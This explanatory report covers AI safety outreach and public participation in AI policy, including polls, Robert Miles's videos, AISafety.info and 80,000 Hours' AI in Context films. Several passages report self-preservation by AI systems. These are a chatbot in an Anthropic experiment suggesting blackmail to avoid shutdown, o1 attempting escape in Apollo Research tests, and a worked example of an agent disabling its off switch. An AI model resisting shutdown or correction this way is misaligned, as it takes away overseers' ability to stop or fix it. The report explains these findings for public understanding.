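# Podcasts, newsletters and explainers on AI safety, and who takes part in AI policy

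## Who takes part in AI policy, and what outreach tries to change

AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. The two fields overlap a good deal. For example, a safety researcher might work out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a governance specialist might draft the law that requires a company to run the test. Some people in both fields worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. They usually attribute this risk to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

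For years, specialists wrote most of the material on AI safety and policy for other specialists. Advocacy groups, journalists and independent creators (people who regularly publish to their own audience on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or a podcast) now also make explainers, which are videos, articles and audio for people who don't know the subject. Some of these makers only want to teach, while others want their audience to act and hope to bring into AI policy people whom officials would not otherwise hear from. It is much harder to establish whether that happens than to count how many people watched.

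### The ways to take part

People who hold no office and work for no AI company can still influence AI policy in several ways. The most formal is the public comment, a written submission to a government body that has asked for views. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) describes how three countries collect comments. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule takes effect, and the website Regulations.gov has been the main channel for comments since 2003. The Australian government often publishes a discussion paper and invites replies. Colombia's officials use Google Forms and advertise on social media. Aaronson and Moreno add that few people respond to these calls, and that those who do tend to be policy insiders.

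People can write to a lawmaker, call one, or sign a petition without being invited. Signing a petition takes less effort because somebody else has written the text. People can also attend a meeting or demonstrate outside one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), includes a photograph of a small group with signs calling for restrictions on AI, outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety on October 5, 2026. People can also vote for a candidate or, in some places, directly on a measure.

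In a citizens' panel, a public body picks residents, usually by lot and with quotas so that the group resembles the population, gives them time and expert briefings, and asks for recommendations. The organiser sets the mix of people in advance, whereas comments, letters, petitions, meetings and votes involve whoever chooses to take part.

### The IAP2 spectrum

These routes also differ in what the decision-maker promises to do with public input. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run public engagement, sorts these promises into five levels. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

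| Level | What the public body promises | What it might mean for an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To give people balanced, objective information | A fact sheet on the draft rule |
| Consult | To listen, and to report how the views affected the decision | A comment period on the draft |
| Involve | To work with people throughout, so that their concerns show in the options | Workshops that begin before a draft exists |
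| Collaborate | To develop the options jointly and follow advice as far as possible | A joint group that writes the draft |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | A binding ballot measure |

IAP2 considers different levels legitimate depending on the goals, the time and money available, and how much people care about the decision. But the lowest level, informing, is not participation. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*, it gives the public no opportunity to influence anything, and consulting is the bare minimum for input, with no dialogue and no chance to work through disagreements. Even under "involve" and "collaborate", the agency still makes the decision. American agencies can rarely offer the "empower" level, because the law generally does not let them hand over their authority.

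A podcast or an explainer belongs at most under "inform" on the IAP2 spectrum, next to the fact sheets and websites that IAP2 lists there. Much AI outreach does not qualify even for that. The Fish and Wildlife Service insists that informing must not involve persuasion and is not a public relations campaign, and a video that a campaign group paid for and that ends by asking viewers to write to a senator is an attempt to persuade. Such advocacy is not improper, but it is different from an agency's duty to explain itself. The spectrum also describes promises by the body that decides, and a podcaster cannot promise that anyone will listen. A podcaster can still direct listeners to a process where such a promise exists, for instance by explaining an open consultation and how to answer it. Letters and petitions mostly fall outside the spectrum, since nobody asked for them or promised a reply.

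### From reach to being heard

Outreach that aims at policy relies on a chain. People have to come across the material, understand it, change their minds or come to care more about the issue, do something about it, and then get a hearing from whoever decides. Evidence for one link says little about the next, and each needs evidence of its own kind:

- Reach needs counts of people and of time, plus some account of who the people are. Viewer-minutes (one minute of a video watched by one person) are a better unit than views, since a view can last a few seconds.
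- Understanding needs a test, with the same questions for people who watched and for similar people who did not.
- Opinion and salience need separate questions. Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. A person can favour strict AI laws for years without ever letting them decide a vote.
- Action needs a record of letters or comments that people really sent, set against the number they would have sent anyway. What people tell a pollster they would do is a weak substitute.
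- Being heard needs some trace in the decision, such as a changed clause, a published response or a lawmaker who cites the letters.

View counts are the easiest of these figures to collect and probably the least informative about effect. The main problem is self-selection, because people who are already interested in AI choose media about it, so the audience differs from the public from the start. Suppose half of the public worries about AI, and a survey of a channel's subscribers finds that 80% of them do. If 78% of those subscribers were already worried when they arrived, the channel raised the share by only two percentage points, even though subscribers differ from the public by 30. A single survey of subscribers can't show how much of that difference the channel caused. An experiment can measure a video's effect by showing it to a random half of a sample and something unrelated to the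 other half, but the sample will include people who would never have chosen to watch the video.

View counts also depend heavily on packaging. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and without any new explanation of the experiment, the video went on to get 10 million views.

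### Number and composition

Even if outreach leads more people to take part, officials may still hear from the same kinds of people as before. The number of participants can grow without changing their composition, meaning the mix by occupation, income, sex, age, place and prior involvement.

In an invented example, a government consultation on an AI rule draws 200 replies. A year later, after a wave of popular videos, the government consults again. The table shows two ways the second round could go.

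| Who replies | First round | Second round, everyone doubles | Second round, only newcomers join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 120 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 120 (48%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 50 (25%) | 100 (25%) | 50 (20%) |
| Public with no prior involvement | 30 (15%) | 60 (15%) | 80 (32%) |
| Total | 200 | 400 | 250 |

A campaign would rather advertise 400 replies than 250. An increase from 200 replies to 400 doubles participation, but newcomers still make up 15% of the replies. In the case with 250 replies, the total grows by only a quarter, but the newcomers' share more than doubles.

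Composition can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. Suppose 80 of the original 200 replies, or 40%, came from women. If the 50 newcomers in the last column all came from one technology podcast and 45 of them were men, women would account for 85 of 250 replies, or 34%. The consultation would have drawn in more outsiders while becoming more male. So anyone claiming that outreach "broadened participation" needs to say which characteristic they mean.

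Who takes part in AI policy matters more when groups disagree, and on AI some of them do. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 57.4% of those aged 18 to 25 thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. Among women the share was 51.0%, and among men 45.1%. Answers to that question barely varied with education, but support for industry funding of AI research rose from 39.3% among people with a high-school education or less to 60.7% among people with a four-year degree. Support also rose with income, from 46.2% below $35,000 a year to 68.2% at $200,000 or more. A consultation full of well-paid graduates would therefore give officials a fair idea of how risky the public thinks AI is, but it would overstate public support for industry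 funding of AI research.

### From elite institutions to the public

AI safety outreach deliberately targeted a narrow audience at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for about a decade, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention, mostly by funding nonprofits and giving grants. The money also helped train people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This hardly counts as public participation on the spectrum, because it aimed to persuade insiders who already had a say.

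By the spring of 2026, part of the AI safety movement was trying to reach the general public. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, had concluded that there was plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but too few people to explain it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, spoke of a "massive awareness gap". The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Working with creators appealed in large part because they already had audiences. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator brought 1.6 million.

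The new approach has critics. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the newspaper that the money behind rival AI camps had polarised the field while AI's effects on civil rights received too little attention. The article, published in the spring, also reported that most experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. By October, Ortutay and Sanders note, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were themselves calling for a slowdown. Janet Oganah, a creator at an AI safety event in Berkeley, said, "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room." Her own audience is about 70% women.

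### What the public worries about

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Asked about AI itself, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs.

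A second study, in October 2025, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. People saw each message a little over three times on average, alongside different messages each time, which is enough to build a ranking. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

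The method forces a choice, so a theme can finish last even if most people find it alarming. Trippenbach and colleagues report concern about loss of control over AI at around 60% in various polls. The test also measured which message people found compelling, but nobody checked whether they went on to sign or write anything, so the top-ranked theme may not produce the most letters. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

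The finding also predates a year in which AI became more prominent in the news. Ortutay and Sanders describe the risk of AI evading human control as an emerging and more pressing concern. In the poll they cover, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll neither confirms nor refutes Seismic's ranking.

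General unease about AI is high in the 2026 polls and fairly steady. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% for late September, from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed. The two results are only roughly comparable because Pew counted a "not sure" group of 16%, but they show no sign of a large swing in opinion between winter and autumn.

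Worry about work is more mixed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Far fewer feared for their own. In Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Eom and colleagues found a similar gap, with 48.6% calling AI very or extremely risky for society and 24.1% for themselves.

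None of these questions measures salience, because none makes people weigh AI against other issues, as an election does. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), on the day of the November midterms, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI, although some voters who answered "the economy" may well have been thinking of AI and their jobs.

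## Robert Miles and AISafety.info: explaining AI risk to a stranger

Robert Miles was explaining on YouTube why an AI system might be hard to control before chatbots made AI widely discussed. He studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, convinced him to take the problem seriously. According to the show notes for AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, he made his first videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. By November 2023 his own channel had 145,000 subscribers, and its top video had about 600,000 views. The channel's description, reproduced on the website Upcarta, offers videos about safety research "for everyone".

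### The "best video" rule

In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles said he wants any video he makes to be the best one on its subject. If he would send a curious person to somebody else's video, he sees no point in making his own. He produces much less as a result. He works slowly, often abandons videos partway through, and publishes at irregular intervals, although YouTube encourages regular uploads.

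He can afford this because he doesn't live on advertising, which in his view pushes creators towards whatever gets the most views. His money comes from viewers, who support him through Patreon, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and similar problems. The fund gave him $60,000 in September 2020. In the fund's report on that round, *September 2020* (2020), fund manager Oliver Habryka wrote that Miles often talks with researchers about which concepts need better explanations. His topics can therefore come from specialists who know they explain something badly.

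The rule is less strict than it sounds. According to AISafety.info's *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a video can meet it by being the best in one particular way or for one particular audience. A podcast only has to be quite good, and a talk can be weaker still. The page attributes this caution to a long-standing worry among AI safety people that poor outreach would give the subject a bad name and attract misdirected attention, but it also says they may have been too cautious.

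Miles also chose YouTube because he thinks everyone overrates books and underrates video as a way for ideas to spread. He told Clearer Thinking that this happens because people like to cite a book when they have only read a summary of it or watched a video about it.

### From a comment bot to AISafety.info

By 2021 Miles was bothered that people watched his videos, enjoyed them and then went on with their lives. They also left far more questions in the comments than he could answer. So he set up a group on Discord, a chat platform, at first for about a hundred of his Patreon supporters, and wrote a bot called Stampy, named after a stamp-collecting machine in an older video.

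Every few hours, Stampy copied a viewer's question from YouTube into the chat. Members discussed it and drafted a reply, which other members could "stamp" if they thought it was good enough. Once the reply had enough stamps, the bot posted it on YouTube. A stamp counted for more if it came from a member whose replies had earned valuable stamps. Each member's score, which set the weight of their stamps, therefore depended on other members' scores, so the program calculated them all together by solving a system of linear equations, with Miles's score fixed at one. In effect, members gained influence by writing replies that Miles, or people whose judgment he trusted, would have approved.

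The project grew into AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about existential risk from AI. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, a call for up to five writers at $2,500 a month, describes ordinary FAQs as either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. On AISafety.info, readers click a question to open its answer, and related questions then appear. They can also search, or ask the editors for an answer that doesn't exist yet.

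In its guide for a writing weekend in June 2023, AISafety.info told volunteers to pick a question, claim its shared document, and draft a few paragraphs with links to longer sources. Others would comment and suggest changes. After plenty of feedback, the writer would call in a reviewer, usually the last step before an answer went live. Writers could use a language model for a first draft only if they disclosed it and knew the subject well enough to catch anything the model made up. The site later added a chatbot. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it searches a curated set of sources and summarises what it finds, with links so that readers can check for errors.

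AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site to dangers on the scale of human extinction, from future systems that can outsmart people and act in ways their makers did not intend. The site aims to inform readers without advocating a particular policy, and to represent all the major positions where safety researchers disagree. These aims put it closer to the "inform" level of the IAP2 spectrum than a campaign video is. But those positions come from people who chose to work on the danger, and a sceptical AI researcher would probably not find the selection balanced.

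### What makes an explanation accessible

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research had to learn to talk to people outside the field. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told a room of creators in Berkeley that the public isn't talking about "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly makes itself more capable) or "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that turn out to pursue goals of their own). "No one will understand you," he said. Ladish made progress once he started introducing himself to people in bars, airports and Ubers as an AI researcher who thought "we might all die". They usually wanted to hear more. This seems like good practice for anyone who writes scripts, because a stranger in a bar, unlike a YouTube audience, can look puzzled or interrupt.

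Specialists often don't notice their own jargon. The forum LessWrong, which hosts much of the writing on AI safety, keeps a list called *AI Safety Public Materials* of posts meant for audiences outside the field. One post is titled "DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor", where DL stands for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. That post may suit machine-learning specialists, whom the list also covers, but a newcomer would stop reading at the title.

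Instead of dropping a technical term, a writer can explain the idea first and name it afterwards, so that a reader who forgets the term still understands the idea. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off if it starts to misbehave?* does this with "corrigibility", a word that Habryka credits to Miles. It first describes a system that stops what it is doing when somebody tries to turn it off, and then gives the term.

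Miles also tends to put a concrete case before the general claim. To explain why general AI would be harder to control than narrow AI, he starts with DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. A person who plays against it will lose, but only at Go, because the program can only act on the board. If the system could act in the wider world, it could anticipate an attempt to switch it off, as it does an opponent's move, and plan around it. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, compared AI to a car, which can manage with bad steering at five miles an hour but needs excellent steering at 150.

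Miles himself raised two problems with concrete examples. They sound silly, because nobody would build a superhuman AI to fetch tea. Any specific prediction of what the AI would do is also probably wrong, because a very capable system would likely find something better. Partway through the interview, he switched from his tea example to a company that tells an AI to maximise its bank balance.

Greenberg raised a natural objection about the bank balance, asking why you couldn't just tell the AI that a million dollars is enough. Miles replied that the AI would still try to make reaching the million more certain. Suppose one plan has a 99% chance of succeeding and otherwise brings in nothing. Its expected value is $990,000. A plan with a 99.9% chance is worth $999,000, so the AI prefers it, and would prefer 99.99% to that. It might aim for billions to be on the safe side, or build more and more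 machinery to check the balance again. The answer relies on expected value, so a writer who wants to cover one idea at a time should probably give this objection its own page.

AISafety.info has had more trouble deciding how much a reader already knows. It launched quietly in October 2023 with 280 answers. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023) announced the site, which aimed to serve "all audiences". One reader, who was not an AI expert, replied that the section for newcomers meant "close to nothing" to someone new to AI. The introduction began by saying that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable", and the reader asked what they were capable of and what kind of systems they were. The editors agreed that the section needed a bit more text and more links, and said they had to weigh gaps in the argument against length.

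The reader had a point, but length is only part of the problem. A writer addressing "all audiences" has no guide to what to leave out. If a page were written for people who have used a chatbot but never read about how one works, an editor could at least check whether each sentence suits them. Percy, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who has worked with non-technical people on AI, makes the broader complaint that much AI safety outreach still consists of text-heavy webpages and complex YouTube lectures, when people in media or government need something more visual and interactive, with room for their own views.

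### The off switch, explained three ways

Most newcomers to AI risk ask why people couldn't just turn a dangerous system off. Here are three invented answers, two of which borrow Miles's tea-making robot. The first is technical:

An agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, where its utility is 1 if the tea arrives and 0 if it does not. Let *q* be the probability that the tea arrives if nobody interferes, *p* the probability that the operator shuts the agent down first, and *c* the amount by which disabling the switch lowers the probability of success. The agent's expected utility is (1 − *p*)*q* if it leaves the switch alone and *q* − *c* if it disables it, so it disables the switch whenever *c* < *pq*.

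With *q* at 0.9, *p* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.05, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.72 and disabling it is worth 0.85. The formula's main advantage is that a reader can see exactly what the argument depends on. The conclusion doesn't follow if the agent can't reach the switch, doesn't know about it, or has a utility function that gives enough weight to accepting a shutdown. The formula also helps explain a worse case that Miles described, in which the system behaves well for as long as people can stop it. Good behaviour lowers *p*, and the agent can wait until *c* is small. But most people would stop reading at "expected utility". The formula is also less precise than it looks, since Miles himself said that nothing in the real world behaves exactly like a utility maximiser.

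The second answer is in plain words:

> Suppose a robot's makers gave it one goal, to get you a cup of tea. On its way to the kettle, it is about to knock over a vase, so you run to hit the off switch. A robot that is off can't make tea, so if it can work that out, it has a reason to keep you away from the switch, even without anger or fear of death. Today's AI systems are not this simple, and most can't stop anyone from turning them off. The worry is about much more capable systems.

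Anyone can follow this version, and it addresses the common assumption that an AI would need feelings to resist. It leaves out the conditions under which the argument fails, apart from the hint in "if it can work that out", and doesn't mention that designers might give the robot a second goal. AISafety.info's answer uses a parent instead of a robot. Even a parent who placed no value on their own life would resist a killer, because a dead parent can't protect a child. This comparison is easier to relate to than the tea example, but it brings love and fear back into an argument that needs neither. The page puts most of its caveats in footnotes. According to one, a calculator accepts correction, and some modern language models arguably do too, but a powerful system that pursues a goal is the hard case.

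Some audiences may need a different plain answer. *Can't we just unplug it?* came out of a discussion with policymakers. Its author treats the technical argument about off switches as a reflex and tries another explanation of why systems can be hard to shut down. The goal-based argument also covers more than switches. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses whether a smart AI would let its developers change its goals and gives the short answer "No, not by default".

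The third answer is overstated:

> The world's top chatbots have tried to escape when their makers moved to shut them down. Soon their makers will have no way to do so.

This is the claim people would remember and repeat, and it has some basis in fact. In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) described tests in which OpenAI's o1 model attempted to escape when shutdown appeared imminent. She also reported the caveats from Apollo Research, which ran the tests. The model made these attempts in a small percentage of cases, after strong prompts to achieve a goal at all costs, and the tests did not show that it could actually escape. These caveats fit in one sentence, and without them the reader can't tell a warning sign in a laboratory from something that happened outside it.

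The evidence has grown since. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a working paper in which researchers gave each of seven newer models a task that would shut down another AI. The magazine presented the results as a sign that fears of insubordinate AI "may already be a reality". So a plain version written today could fairly mention experiments, which Miles could not do with his tea robot in 2021. "Soon there will be no switch" is still a prediction, and the overstated version gives no reason to believe it.

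### Attention and accuracy

Drew Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in a video title, which he says brought 10 million views. "Blackmail" fits what the chatbot in Anthropic's experiment suggested it might do. "Murder" has a basis too, because Anthropic's researchers also tested a scenario in which a person's life was at stake. But that scenario was simulated, as the online magazine Huxley notes, and nobody was in danger. The new title also drew attention away from the experiment's main subject to a side detail.

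In his defence, a video has to attract viewers before it can explain anything, and the people who clicked could hear what Anthropic had really done. The people who didn't click are a bigger problem, because the title was the only explanation they got. If one in twenty of those who saw the title clicked, 10 million views would mean that people read the word "murder" about 190 million times without watching the video. Nobody appears to have checked what either group came away believing. Spartz has since moved from covering industry news towards stories about how superhuman AI could take over, because, he said, stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

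In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, launched an advertising campaign against the race to build superintelligence, with a video meant for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned for New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that neither the video nor the campaign's website defined superintelligence, and that viewers might even confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The user also objected that MIRI used the video to arouse feelings about human extinction and then asked people to oppose superintelligence, without explaining why superintelligence would lead to extinction.

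Another user, Caleb Biddulph, replied in the same thread that "artificial superintelligence" more or less explains itself, and that the longer name may help people see that the campaign isn't about today's AI. He added that people who don't follow AI news probably haven't heard of the administration's new name either. He said many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of killer AI from films such as *The Terminator*. Biddulph thought AI safety already had plenty of intellectual introductions, and that many people respond better to an emotional appeal first and the arguments later. rcc agreed that emotion was a good way to start, but doubted that people would connect a film robot with the AI they know, which is mostly bad helpdesk chatbots.

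Biddulph is probably right about the word "superintelligence", since most people can guess roughly what it means. But they would need to be told why it would kill anyone, and even a short reason, such as the argument about the off switch, takes several sentences. Still, everyone in the thread was guessing about strangers on a forum for people who know the subject well. A test on outsiders, like those researchers have run on other AI messages, would be better evidence than the whole thread.

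### Whether the videos brought people in

Several people have credited Miles with bringing newcomers into AI safety, but all of them already worked in or near the field. In 2020, Habryka explained why his fund had just paid for more videos. He wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had found it through Miles's channel. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The average number of views per video had grown about fivefold since an earlier grant, to over 100,000. But Habryka was very uncertain about what those views meant, and he put at least a 5% probability on growth being bad for the field at that point.

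A second figure comes from an early 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a group that helped people into the field. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser estimated from the timing of responses that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience. That suggests many of his viewers cared enough to fill in a form about AI safety. It doesn't show that his videos first interested them in the subject, or that they went on to work in the field. The host of the AGI Show went further and credited Miles with educating thousands of people, "including many now working on advocacy, policy, and technical research", but the show notes give no count.

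A better test would be to ask new entrants how they first heard of AI safety and whether they would have found it anyway. Some surely would have, since people who choose to watch a technical video about AI are already curious about it. The test would also need to cover their backgrounds. The analysis of the AI Safety Support survey divides respondents into industry and academia, so it gives little information about people from outside both. Habryka liked that Miles presented AI safety to a technical audience as a computer science problem and aimed to interest future researchers instead of drawing the largest possible crowd. If Miles succeeded at that, the people he brought in probably knew something about computing already but were new to AI safety.

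## AI in Context: an explainer video with ten million views

Robert Miles built his audience over about ten years. AI in Context reached a much larger one with its first long film. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours launched the YouTube channel, which Aric Floyd presents, in July 2025. Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025) came out on July 9. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By the spring of 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting more than 10 million.

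The film retells AI 2027, a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project had published that April. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to do more and more of its AI research. During 2027, its systems advance from automating all coding to superintelligence, and people have to choose between slowing down and racing ahead. One ending is human extinction. In the better one, humanity survives, but a few people hold an unprecedented share of power.

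### Making the film

For more than a decade, 80,000 Hours had published newsletters, articles and very long podcasts. Its new video team picked AI 2027 because it was a story, which they thought people would watch even from an unfamiliar channel. They thought a film on why AI might threaten humanity would need an audience that already trusted the presenter. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, thinking that specific predictions take more trust than a general argument with its assumptions laid out. Both may be right, since viewers need less trust to watch a video than to believe its predictions.

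Floyd used to be an actor and knew the subject well. Phoebe Brooks, who came from the film world, managed the project and produced and edited the video. The team had meant to make an explainer like those of the news site Vox, but the result was closer to cinema, which they call a lucky accident. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, had already heard an interview with the scenario's writers, read the whole text and seen Drew Spartz's film about it. Trazzi (2025) wrote in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that the board-game elements in Floyd's film still made the story more concrete.

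The video took about nine weeks to make. The subject was mostly settled from the start, so the team went straight to the outline and script, which took three or four weeks. Shooting took three days, and editing another four and a half weeks. Colleagues, volunteers and technical advisers commented on drafts, and one round of editing could bring more than 200 comments. The script kept changing until the last minute, so the team had to reshoot some scenes and record new voiceover. Writing is still the main reason the channel doesn't release more films.

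### The launch and the thumbnails

80,000 Hours announced the film in a newsletter to more than 500,000 subscribers. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* mentioned that US Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read the scenario, and said the film would cover its key points in 40 minutes. The announcement gave a new channel an audience on its first day, but if every subscriber had watched once, they would have made up less than 6% of the 8.9 million views the film had by December.

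Most of the remaining viewers came through YouTube. The click-through rate, the share of people who click when they see a video's title and thumbnail (preview image), rose over time. The team took this as a sign that these strangers liked the film better than the newsletter's readers did. But the team was also changing the title and thumbnail during the same weeks, which could have raised the rate too.

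In a later post on its methods, 80,000 Hours described making dozens of thumbnails for each film, most of them after the launch. YouTube lets a channel show different thumbnails to different people and compare the results, and the team calls this testing crucial. The team runs each test for about six hours because the numbers often shift between the third hour and the sixth. It usually changes titles and thumbnails at different times so it can tell which change made the difference, and it drops a thumbnail that is clearly failing without waiting for statistical significance. Somebody checks the figures almost continuously for the first few days.

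At least two of the channel's first three winning thumbnails were probably made after launch day. Big text and graphs did well, while Floyd's face only sometimes helped. The team once tried to pick winners in advance with paid ads, but the results didn't match later results on YouTube. A creator without staff could easily copy the big text, but would struggle to keep up the constant checking.

### The "MechaHitler" film

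The channel's next film was about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok started praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) gives the film's title as "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one" and its release date as October 2, 2025. *Our videos*, on the 80,000 Hours website, lists it as "MechaHitler: Anatomy of an AI Meltdown".

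On Christmas Eve 2025 the team published a retrospective on both films, with these figures:

| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Production time | About 9 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
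| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The retrospective dates the view counts to December 2024, which must be a mistake for 2025, because the first film came out seven months after that date. The staff costs are also rough, because the team assumed the MechaHitler film took the same 450 hours of staff time as the first. Dividing that film's total cost by the hours watched gives 42 cents per hour, slightly more than the team's figure of 39 cents.

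The MechaHitler film had a higher click-through rate than the AI 2027 film, and viewers watched a larger share of it. But people shared the AI 2027 film more. About 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the MechaHitler film. The team also guesses that the Grok story trails off in its second half, and that a channel's second film is less of a novelty. Hank Green, a popular science creator, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice, but the team saw no obvious jump in views afterwards. The AI 2027 film had also been out for three months longer, though by December both films were gaining views slowly. The team's latest published counts, from around March 2026, are just over 10 million views for the AI 2027 film and 3 million for the MechaHitler film.

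The AI 2027 film cost eleven cents per hour of viewing, but the team doesn't know how much good an hour of viewing does. It guesses between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On that guess, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33 for the AI 2027 film, and between about $1.20 and $117 for the MechaHitler film. The team says that even under the most pessimistic of these assumptions, video is among the cheaper programmes it considers worthwhile.

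### Putting a value on a minute

In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels like this one on a single scale. Both had an interest in the result as funders. Marcus Abramovitch recommended grants for Manifund, a funding platform that had paid for AI safety videos, and Austin Chen was thinking about a fellowship for creators. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

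Views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The product of the first three terms is the number of minutes people watched. The other three are judgments:

- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for someone with more influence, money or talent. Most values should fall between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might get a billion.
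- Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys something important, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. If you would swap four minutes of the video for one of Miles's, its fidelity is 0.25.
- Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one you most want people to hear. Someone who wants AI development to speed up could give Floyd's film −1, and every extra viewer would then count as a loss.

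Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Floyd's film had 1.4 million watch hours by December, or 84 million minutes. At a cost of $160,000, that is 525 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. Abramovitch used a cost of $126,000 because Floyd had given him a lower figure for staff time. For Miles's channel, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million minutes and a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar.

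Abramovitch rated Miles's audience at 12 because almost everyone he asked named Miles first, and several people said they worked in AI safety partly because of his videos. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition, and Floyd's film got 0.5. The table below starts from an assumed audience weight of 4 for the film, the same weight Abramovitch gave the animated channel Rational Animations, and an alignment of 1 for both Miles and the film. It then changes one value at a time.

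| Assumption | Film's audience × fidelity | Miles's audience × fidelity | Film, per dollar | Miles, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All minutes count equally | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 525 | 32 |
| Miles's minutes count for more | 4 × 0.5 | 12 × 1 | 1,050 | 379 |
| Harsher view of the film | 2 × 0.25 | 12 × 1 | 263 | 379 |
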